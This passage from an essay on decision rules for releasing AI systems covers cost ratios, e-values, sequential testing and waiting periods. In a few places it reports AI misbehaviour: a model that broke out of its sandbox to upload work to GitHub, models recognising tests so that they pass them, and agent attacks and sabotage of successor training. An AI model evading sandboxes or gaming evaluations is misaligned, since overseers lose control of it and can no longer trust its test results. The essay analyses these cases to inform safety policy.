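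Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how often each step would succeed, so they asked a language model, playing five kinds of security expert, to estimate the rates for five AI models from published test results. When attackers and defenders share the same model, moving from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defenders' losses. Better AI speeds up both sides, but it doesn't make users install patches any faster.

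Giving defenders a head start changes this. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the laboratory does best by giving defenders exclusive access to the new model for 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimated success rates, with one flaw to fix, a head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

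The 24-week figure comes from an example with invented success rates and is not a recommendation. The best length depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory, which nobody outside it can observe. For the example, Landolt and colleagues chose a cost from the range in which a limited head start is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is only 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also note that the laboratory may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, because it uses its own cost of delay.

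Their model assumes that attackers cannot get the new system, or anything equivalent, during the head start. Commey drops that assumption and lets attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. In the basic case, attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so restricting the system delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

Under Commey's formula, a 24-week head start has about a 58% chance of working in the basic case. A head start works if a typical selected defender has protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, even a one-year head start can have only an 11% chance.

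Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. The head start comes out best in the basic case, just ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
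| Head start, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges assumed and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations if the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% if they are wide. It does better when casual misuse is severe and worse when the benefits of open access are large. Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile because they deter casual misuse, even though skilled attackers can remove them.

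Commey chose all these values for illustration, and the model leaves out events, such as a leak, that would give attackers and defenders a substitute at the same time. Commey says the quantities that still need measuring include how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how much harm casual attackers would do with a public model, and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

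## What if the probabilities and costs cannot be stated?

The formula 1/(1 + L) gives an exact bar only to someone who can put numbers on the danger and on both errors. Many people doubt that anyone can do this for the worst harms from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for this doubt in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

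### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does with similar drivers. These cases are called a reference class, and human extinction caused by AI doesn't have one. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers do this for asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governments' responses to it.

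That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting) tried to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.25% to 12%. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

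Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. On one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better, and on another rule, about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore report 1% for dangers with a true probability of one in a million, and the error would never be detected. With an L of 10,000, a developer should hold a system if the probability of danger is 1% and release it if the probability is one in a million.

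The costs may be no easier to state. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, and by how much. They think restricting access to powerful AI could make catastrophes more likely, partly because many applications would then share the weaknesses of a few models. If they are right, even a correct hold could do more harm than a miss, which would make L negative.

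On this view, a developer who calculates a stopping probability of 0.99% has only combined two guesses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint, drawing on experience in environmental policy. It recommends examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure.

### How far the objection reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their objection at governments, which have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict. They accept that forecasts may help companies. Their objection is therefore not mainly about a developer deciding whether to hold back its own system, although the developer has the same trouble finding a reference class.

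The trouble is also worse for some dangers than for others. Someone running a request filter can measure how often harmful requests occur. For the behaviour of future systems, there is much less to count. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that an extrapolation from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about. (Many developers avoid estimating probabilities of harm by using capability thresholds instead.)

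Anyone who releases a system is acting as if the odds of danger are below 1 to L, even if they refuse to state a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves urge governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's former name), Aryeh Englander replied that unreliable forecasts also make it hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

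The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This amounts to testing the hypothesis "safe" rather than "dangerous", which nearly settles the outcome when the evidence is weak. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that precaution can be warranted but needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their own software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

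Resilience may well be worthwhile whatever the probability of catastrophe. A release decision has no such option, because either releasing the system or withholding it could be a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They also think the incidents support their claim that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the harm is still small. They now see enough evidence about autonomous hacking to call for urgent action, though they say nobody can yet be certain how it will affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Requiring "enough evidence" still sets a bar, but it is hard for anyone else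 to tell where that bar is without a number.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability is a poor summary of ignorance and suggests giving two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you know of only one side with a star, so the Belief is one in six. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six.

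An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% could mean very different things. They might have no ignorance at all, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or they might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. With L at 100, the bar is 0.99%. The first expert's numbers are both above it, while the second's are on either side, so the second expert's evidence doesn't settle the matter. Lohn's method makes that visible, but the developer still has to decide what to do. (Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, because experts' evidence can conflict.)

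### Break-even analysis

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a range, and sometimes every probability in that range leads to the same decision. Break-even analysis finds the point where the decision would change.

Suppose that everyone puts the prior in the running example somewhere between 1% and 10%. A clean test divides the odds of danger by eight. At a prior of 10% the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 72, and at a prior of 1% they fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 792. If L is below 72, everyone should therefore support releasing a system that passes the test. If L is above 792, nobody should. The dispute over the prior matters only between those values, where the break-even prior depends on L:

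| L | After a clean test, release if the prior is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8% |
| 100 | 7.4% |
| 200 | 3.8% |
| 400 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% |

By the same calculation, everyone should support a hold on a flagged system if L is above 22. So if L is between 22 and 72, following the test is right at every prior from 1% to 10%, and nobody needs to argue about the prior.

When people disagree more widely about the probability, more values of L are in dispute. With the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12%, the disputed values run from about 59 to about 3,200. That range is only an illustration, because the experts were forecasting extinction by 2100, not judging one system.

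Someone still has to choose the ends of the range, decide whose opinions count, and vouch for the test. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system recognises the test and passes as often as a safe one, the disputed values of L for a 1% to 10% prior run from about 42 to about 466, instead of from 72 to 792. An L of 60 would then fall inside the disputed range, so a clean test would no longer settle the decision.

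### Decision curves

Decision curve analysis varies the cost ratio instead. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 for comparing medical tests and prediction models. It measures each policy by its net benefit, in units of dangerous systems caught:

net benefit = dangerous systems held − (safe systems held / L)

Releasing every system has a net benefit of zero. The following table applies the formula to the three cut-offs from the running example, with 50 dangerous systems in 1,000:

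| L | High cut-off | Middle cut-off | Low cut-off | Hold all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.7 | −18.3 | −100.7 | −266.7 |
| 30 | 32.5 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 33.5 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 | 34.0 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

Plotting these figures gives one curve for each policy. Of these policies, the middle cut-off is best if L is between about 13 and 65, and the low cut-off is best if L is between about 65 and 500. Someone who puts L at 20 and someone who puts it at 60 can therefore agree on the middle cut-off.

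The curves are most helpful for choosing between tests. The improved test, with a d′ of 3, catches more dangerous systems than the original and holds back fewer safe ones. Its net benefit is higher at every value of L, so unless the extra testing is very expensive, a developer can justify paying for it without deciding how bad a miss is.

But the method needs a base rate. Doctors can often count how many of their patients turn out to have a disease, whereas the 5% here is an assumption. If only 5 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, following the original test would be better than releasing everything only if L was above about 44. The developer also has to decide which values of L are reasonable enough to plot.

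### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest, which requires no prior. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been. Holding a safe system has a regret of 1, releasing a dangerous one has a regret of L, and the two correct decisions have none.

For a choice between holding and releasing a system, this means holding whenever L is above 1. The rule is hardly usable for releasing AI systems, because if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the developer has to hold the system whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a billion.

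The minimax-regret rule becomes less extreme if the developer uses it to set a test's cut-off. The expected regret is then the miss rate times L if the system is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate if it is safe. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. With L at 100 and a d′ of 2.12, they are equal at a miss rate of 0.64% and a false-alarm rate of 64%. The developer would hold back about 610 of the 950 safe systems, compared with about 370 at the cut-off that minimises expected loss for a 5% base rate.

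A developer who thought 17% of such systems were dangerous would choose the same 64% cut-off by the ordinary cost calculation. Using minimax regret therefore amounts to assuming a prior of 17%, which is fairly pessimistic. Someone who finds that figure absurd has a good reason to reject the result.

Adding an option that nobody would take can also change the rule's result. Suppose L is 3, so the worst regret is 1 for a hold and 3 for a release, and the developer holds. Now add the option of publishing the model's weights, which would be 4 units better than an ordinary release if the system is safe but would do 20 units of damage if it is dangerous. Publishing has the highest worst regret, at 20, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the regret of holding a safe system to 5 and of releasing one in the ordinary way to 4, so the developer should now release. Whoever lists the options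 can therefore influence the decision a lot, as can whoever estimates L.

### Many theories, weighted by evidence

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a cautious upper limit on the probability of harm. The limit is meant for a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that are too risky, but the idea also applies to decisions about whether to release a system.

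Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could give too low a figure if the member who is right is in the minority. Using the highest estimate would avoid that, but the most alarmed member would always decide the estimate. Bengio and colleagues instead multiply each theory's estimate by the probability that the theory is right, given the evidence so far, and use the original estimate from the theory with the highest product.

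Here is a fictional committee of four:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 4.9% | 20% | 0.98% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |

The weighted average is 1.6%, but theory C has the highest product, so the cautious limit is 20%. If theory B is right, more evidence will raise its weight and lower C's, and the limit will eventually fall to 2%.

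Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations from an unchanging source, the true probability of harm will be no higher than this limit once there is enough evidence. How much is enough depends on further assumptions. If theory D is right, a limit of 20% is far too low until that evidence has been collected. The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list with a weight above zero, which is a strong requirement if nobody has a good theory. They give a second version for observations that are not independent, and note that a tighter limit is generally less likely to hold.

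Somebody has to choose the theories and their starting weights, say what counts as harm, and set the acceptable level of risk. A developer who sets that level from L should avoid counting its caution twice. With L at 20, the bar is 4.8%, so the developer should release the system if it uses the average of 1.6% and hold it back if it uses the limit of 20%. Using the limit instead of the average has the same effect as multiplying L by 15.

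### When the stakes are set after the results

Sometimes people can state the costs only after they see the test results. A developer might plan a small trial of its system, get unusually reassuring results and decide to publish the weights instead. A missed danger would then do far more harm than the developer assumed when it designed the test.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) uses a vaccination example to show that ordinary significance levels don't allow for this. The same numbers can be applied to the release of an AI system. Suppose the hypothesis is "this system is dangerous", and the developer wants its expected loss to be at most 1 unit if that is true. If the system is dangerous, the loss would be 20 units from a small trial, 100 from a general release and 500 from publishing the weights. The p-value is the chance that a dangerous system would produce results at least as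 reassuring as those observed.

If the small trial were the only option, the developer could go ahead at a p-value of 5% or less, because 5% of 20 is 1. By the same reasoning it would require 1% for a general release and 0.2% for publishing the weights. It therefore seems natural to look at the p-value and take the boldest step that it permits. But a dangerous system then has a 4% chance of getting a small trial, a 0.8% chance of a general release and a 0.2% chance of having its weights published:

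4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6

The expected loss is 2.6 times the limit, even though each step alone would have stayed within it. The most misleading results also lead to the largest stakes. With more options, the expected loss can grow without bound.

It doesn't help if the developer considers only one bold step, as long as the choice of step depends on the results. (Grünwald's example of this gives 3 times the limit. His stated rule would not act on p-values between 1% and 2%, however, so the correct figure seems to be 2.)

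He solves this by replacing the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative number that the developer calculates from the results by a method chosen in advance. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The developer then takes the boldest step whose loss, if the system is dangerous, is no more than the e-value times the limit.

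The proof is short. With a limit of 1, the loss from a dangerous system is never more than the e-value, and the e-value averages at most 1 for dangerous systems, so the average loss is at most 1 too. It makes no difference who set the losses, or when, or whether they had seen the results. Grünwald also proves that any sensible rule with this guarantee must be equivalent to one based on an e-value. (E-values have a related advantage when developers look at results repeatedly.)

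A likelihood ratio is an e-value if its denominator is the probability of the result under the hypothesis being tested, which here is that the system is dangerous. In the running example, a clean result is 8 times as probable for a safe system as for a dangerous one, so its e-value is 8. A flag has an e-value of 0.22. Dangerous systems get a clean result 10% of the time and a flag 90% of the time, so their average e-value is 1. The small trial requires an e-value of 20, so 8 is too low for it. The 915 clean prompts in Kaur's calculation would give an e-value of about 100, which is enough for a general release but not for publishing the weights.

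In exchange for this flexibility, the developer needs stronger evidence for each step than it would if that step were fixed in advance. In one standard problem, Grünwald finds that the e-value version of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one. Statisticians have only been developing e-values systematically since 2019, and many common problems don't have a good one yet.

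Because the rule uses no prior, it has the same weakness as any fixed cap on misses. The developer also has to choose the limit on expected loss, and someone has to estimate how much damage each kind of release would do if the system were dangerous. E-values let them postpone that estimate, but if it is too low, the guarantee does not hold.

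## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

So far, the developer has had to hold or release a system as soon as it saw the test result, but it can also postpone the decision and test again. Another test is worthwhile if its result could change the decision and the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of the test and the delay.

### The value of another test

In the running example with L at 100, a developer without a test does best to hold every system, at an expected cost of 0.95 per system (counting a false alarm as 1). Acting on the test's result lowers this to 0.69, so the test is worth up to 0.26. If a false alarm means a six-month hold, 0.26 equals about seven weeks of delay, and a test that takes longer isn't worth waiting for.

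Suppose the developer can repeat the test, and each result is independent of the others. With L at 100, it should hold a system if the odds of danger are higher than 1 to 100:

| Results so far | Odds of danger | Best action now | Could one more result change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | Hold | Yes, a clean result gives 1 to 152 |
| One clean | 1 to 152 | Release | Yes, a flag gives 1 to 34 |
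| One flag | 1 to 4.2 | Hold | No, a clean result gives 1 to 34 |
| Two clean | 1 to 1,216 | Release | No, a flag gives 1 to 270 |

After one clean result, a second test is worth 0.39, more than the first test was worth, because the second would catch 90% of the dangerous systems that the developer is about to release. After two clean results, a third test can't change the decision, so the developer should normally stop testing and release the system.

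Looking only one test ahead can be misleading, though. After a single flag, one clean result would not justify a release, but two would. The next test alone is therefore worth nothing, while the option of running two more is worth about 0.33. After two clean results, two flags in a row would justify a hold, but they are so unlikely that the extra tests are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.02.

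### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule that saves the developer from planning for every possible sequence of results. In his sequential probability ratio test, the developer chooses the miss rate and false-alarm rate it will accept, then multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results as they arrive. It keeps testing until the product reaches one of two boundaries:

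hold if the product is at least (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

release if the product is at most miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the boundaries are 9.9 and about 0.011. In the running example, a flag multiplies the product by 4.5 and a clean result divides it by 8. Two flags bring it to 20.25, so the developer holds the system. Two clean results bring it to 0.016, which is still slightly above the lower boundary. A third brings it to 0.002, so the developer releases the system.

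The upper boundary limits false alarms because every sequence of results that ends in a hold must be at least 9.9 times as probable for a dangerous system as for a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences shows that the detection rate is at least 9.9 times the false-alarm rate. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed about 10%. The same argument at the lower boundary limits the miss rate to about 1%. These limits hold even if the developer checks Wald's boundaries after every result, whereas an ordinary test would lose its guarantee if the developer did that and stopped when it liked the answer.

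A developer who fixed the number of tests in advance would need at least five to meet both limits, and would hold any system with three or more flags. This is how the two methods compare:

| | Five tests every time | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a safe system | 5 | 3.8 on average |
| Tests for a dangerous system | 5 | 2.5 on average |
| False-alarm rate | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Miss rate | 0.9% | 0.4% |

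Wald's test needs fewer trials because most systems give lopsided results early on, and the systems with mixed results get the extra trials. About one safe system in eight needs more than five trials. The number of trials has no maximum, so a developer with a deadline has to decide beforehand what to do if the results are still between the boundaries.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Wald's method to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They report that when the ability really is absent, the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed number of trials with the same guarantees. For borderline systems, it can need just as many. In the running example, a system that the test flags 58% of the time would need about five tests on average, the same as the fixed plan.

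Wald's test doesn't use the base rate, so it can lead to a different decision than weighing the costs would. With L at 100 and a base rate of 5%, the costs favor release after two clean results, but Wald's test with a 1% limit on misses requires a third. If half of all such systems were dangerous, the odds that this one is dangerous would be 1 to 64 after two clean results, and both methods would require another test.

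Multiplying the likelihood ratios is only right if the results are independent, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a dangerous system had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, and passed the tests it recognised as often as a safe system would. The developer would then need eight clean results in a row instead of three. If half of all dangerous systems recognised every test, no number of clean results would be enough. The figure for Astra doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

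### Decisions that cannot be undone

A developer can end a hold at any time. It can also usually withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of asymmetry in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area that could not be restored. They showed that the chance to use better information later is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even for someone who is not averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

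Suppose that publishing a safe model's weights is worth 20 units, or 19 if the developer waits six months. Suppose also that publishing a dangerous model's weights does 1,000 units of damage. If the chance of danger is 1%, publishing now has an expected value of 9.8 units, which is better than never publishing. But if six months of study would expose any danger, waiting and then deciding has an expected value of 18.8 units. A developer that compared only "now" with "never" would publish immediately and give up 9 units of expected value.

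If the study would expose nothing, waiting would cost about 1 unit and achieve nothing. In general, the developer should wait if:

odds of danger × share of dangerous systems that the wait exposes × L > 1

Here L is the damage from a miss divided by the cost of the delay. In the example, the wait is worthwhile if it would expose at least about 10% of dangerous systems. This rule adds one term to the basic rule for holding a system. The basic rule lacks that term because it treats a hold as preventing all the damage.

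In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied how the prospect of better science should affect consumption of something whose harm builds up over time. They found that it can justify more caution now, but only under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. The same prospect is also a reason to take more risk today, since people who learn more will be able to adjust later.

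Delay can be irreversible too, since some people will die before the benefits arrive, as in Bostrom's calculations.

### Learning from use

The case for delay assumes that evidence arrives while the developer waits. Some problems may come to light only when people use the system.

Joshua Gans makes this objection in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He finds that learning about harms by observing real use generally favours faster adoption, because the harms surface sooner and regulators can react to them. The case is stronger if society can reverse adoption. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman are more cautious in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and some industries may be unable to stop using the technology after things go wrong. The best policy is then to adopt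 it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave an example of learning from use. Limited internal use of a model that works on its own for long periods had exposed failures that earlier tests missed. In one case, restrictions were meant to stop the model from uploading its work to the code-hosting site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) so that it could upload the work. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. It also concluded that checking each action separately is no longer enough, because the problem may lie in a sequence of actions that takes days.

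To see when use is the better teacher, compare a month of laboratory testing with a month of limited use. Testing does no damage but may expose fewer problems. If the system is dangerous, limited use does some share of the total damage before the developer can withdraw it. Limited use is better if:

chance that use exposes the danger × (1 − share of damage already done) > chance that testing exposes it

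If use would expose 60% of dangerous systems and testing only 20%, limited use is better as long as less than two-thirds of the damage happens before the developer withdraws the system. (The benefits to users during the month strengthen the case.)

For published weights, the share is close to 100%, because the developer can't withdraw them and anything learned from use comes too late. It could also be very high in a small trial if one user is enough to cause the harm, as with a biological weapon. It may be tiny for an agent that occasionally goes beyond its instructions on a company's own computers. The limits Kaivanto describes for regulatory sandboxes are a way to keep the share low. So the two sides may agree about how much people learn from use, and the better policy for the same model can differ from one danger to another.

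### Fixed waiting periods

Under Wald's rule, testing stops when the evidence is strong enough. A fixed waiting period makes testing last a minimum time, however good the early results are. That wastes time on obviously safe systems, but it can protect testing from commercial pressure. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

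Several proposals for waiting periods appeared in November and early December 2026:

| Proposal | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | Using a new frontier model to improve future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Using a much more capable model to advance the next ones |
| A post by annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
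| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days of public use | Using the model to build its successor |

The proposals focus on use inside the company because a model can do harm there before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that internal use could lead to misuse or loss of control, and that someone could steal the stored weights. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post, argues that delaying public release is risky unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

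Anthropic's rule is meant to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law, and that safety work would be exempt. It also reports that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

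How much evidence does a wait have to produce? Suppose a system has passed the test in the running example, so the odds of danger are 1 to 152, and that a six-month hold still costs 1 unit. The table shows the share of the remaining dangerous systems that a wait before public release would have to expose:

| Wait | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 1.2% |
| 60 days | 50% | 5% |
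| 90 days | 75% | 7.5% |

The public loses less when waiting for more evidence blocks only AI research than when it blocks a release, so the wait could be justified even if it uncovered fewer dangerous systems.

Fourteen days is short by current testing standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent about three of them evaluating it.

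If the tests are short, a developer can make up for a lack of time by using more computers to run thousands of them in parallel. But more computers won't let a three-week task finish within a 14-day wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) thinks the minimum wait should possibly rise because problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are harder to bring out in a short period.

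Waiting can also reduce a danger without revealing anything new about the model. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those repairs could make theft or escape less likely, but they don't show whether the next model will be dangerous.

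If developers can only run safety tests while they wait, they may miss the kind of failure that OpenAI found through use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring public use first to solve this. He argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is even less fit to build its successor, since monitoring that can't catch a user making a biological weapon can't be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model's training. This argument is persuasive for failures of monitoring and control but weaker for misuse, because a company's own researchers are a small, vetted group, while the public includes people who want to build weapons. A model could be safe enough for the researchers and still too dangerous to release, and Patel's rule would then pressure the company to release it anyway.

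Waiting periods may slow AI progress less than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put them into the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Requiring a 60-day wait for each new model delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Research continues in the meantime with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock present this as a weakness, because Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. If the purpose is to test each model before it helps build another, though, a small effect on progress is an advantage, because it makes the wait cheap. (The figures come from a single model of a process that nobody has yet observed.)

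Outsiders also need a way to check that the developer waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check its 14 days, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as exempt safety research. Under annawang's proposal, the waiting period starts when the developer files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Even a small change to the weights would produce a different hash, so the filing would show that a particular version of the model existed on that date. The auditor would still need access to the company's records to find out whether anyone had used the model in the meantime.

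## How do errors add up over repeated tests and releases?

The error rates in the running example are for one test of one system. Developers run many tests on each model, repeat some of them, and release one model after another. Each additional test is another chance to make a mistake.

| What the developer repeats | Chance of an error each time | Number of times | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
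| Tests of a dangerous system, until it passes | 10% | up to 7 | 52% |
| Checks for different dangers on a safe system | 5% | 10 | 40% |
| Releases after a clean result | 0.65% | 20 | 12% |
| Looks at the growing results of one test on a safe system | 5% | 10 | nearly 20% |

The first three rows assume that the errors are independent, so the chance of at least one error in n tries is 1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ.

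If retest results are independent, a dangerous system has a new 10% chance of passing each time. But if the test misses the same dangerous systems every time, 10% of dangerous systems will pass no matter how often they are retested.

A regulator who sees only the final pass will overestimate how strongly it indicates safety. Nearly every safe system also passes within seven tries, so passing within seven tries has a likelihood ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.125 for a single clean result. The probability of danger is then 2.7% instead of 0.65%. Even one hidden retest would put it at 1.03%, just above the 0.99% bar for an L of 100. Retesting after a repair is more defensible, as long as the developer has fixed the danger and not just the system's answers to that test.

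Independence means that a false alarm on the hacking test doesn't make one on the biology test any more or less likely. If the ten checks always gave false alarms together, the chance of at least one false alarm would be only 5%.

To get 20 releases, the developer in the running example has to test about 26 systems and hold six, of which five are safe. There is a 12% chance that at least one of the 20 releases is dangerous. The bar may still be right, because 20 releases also bring roughly 20 times the benefits of one. If the costs simply add up, the right bar for one release is right for all of them. This changes if someone has promised a limit on the total risk. Keeping the chance of any dangerous release below 5% would require each released system to have a probability of danger of at most 0.26%. Requiring a second independent clean result would lower that probability to 0.08%, and the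 chance of any dangerous release among the 20 to 1.6%. If all the tests share a blind spot, the average number of dangerous releases stays the same, but they are more likely to come in clusters.

The last row comes from clinical trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that testing accumulating data ten times at the 5% level raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Each test includes all the earlier data, so ten of them produce fewer errors than ten independent tests would, but the errors still grow with the number of tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. If the hypothesis is "this system is safe", that rejection is a false alarm,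 but if it is "this system is dangerous", a developer who keeps collecting data until the results look good enough will eventually release a dangerous system.

### Correcting for several checks

*Performing multiple test in a single experiment* distinguishes the error rate for each comparison from the error rate for the whole experiment. Researchers who test 100 useless drugs at the 5% level should expect to declare about five of them effective, even though each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm.

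Bonferroni's correction would limit each of the ten checks to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm would then fall from 40% to 4.9%, and it couldn't exceed 5% even if the checks were not independent.

The correction also causes more misses. Suppose each check has a d′ of 2.12, as in the running example, and a dangerous system has only one of the ten dangers. The check for that danger misses it 32% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 67% of the time at 0.5%. With a base rate of 5% and independent checks, the correction lowers the total cost only if L is below about 15. A developer who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore accept more false alarms.

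Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use a less wasteful correction based on Simes's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten checks and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If all ten checks on a system give a p-value of 4% for the hypothesis "safe", Bonferroni's correction raises no alarm, because none is below 0.5%, but Simes's method does, because the largest is below 5%. Ten mild warnings are hard to explain by chance if the checks are independent.

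### Planned looks at growing data

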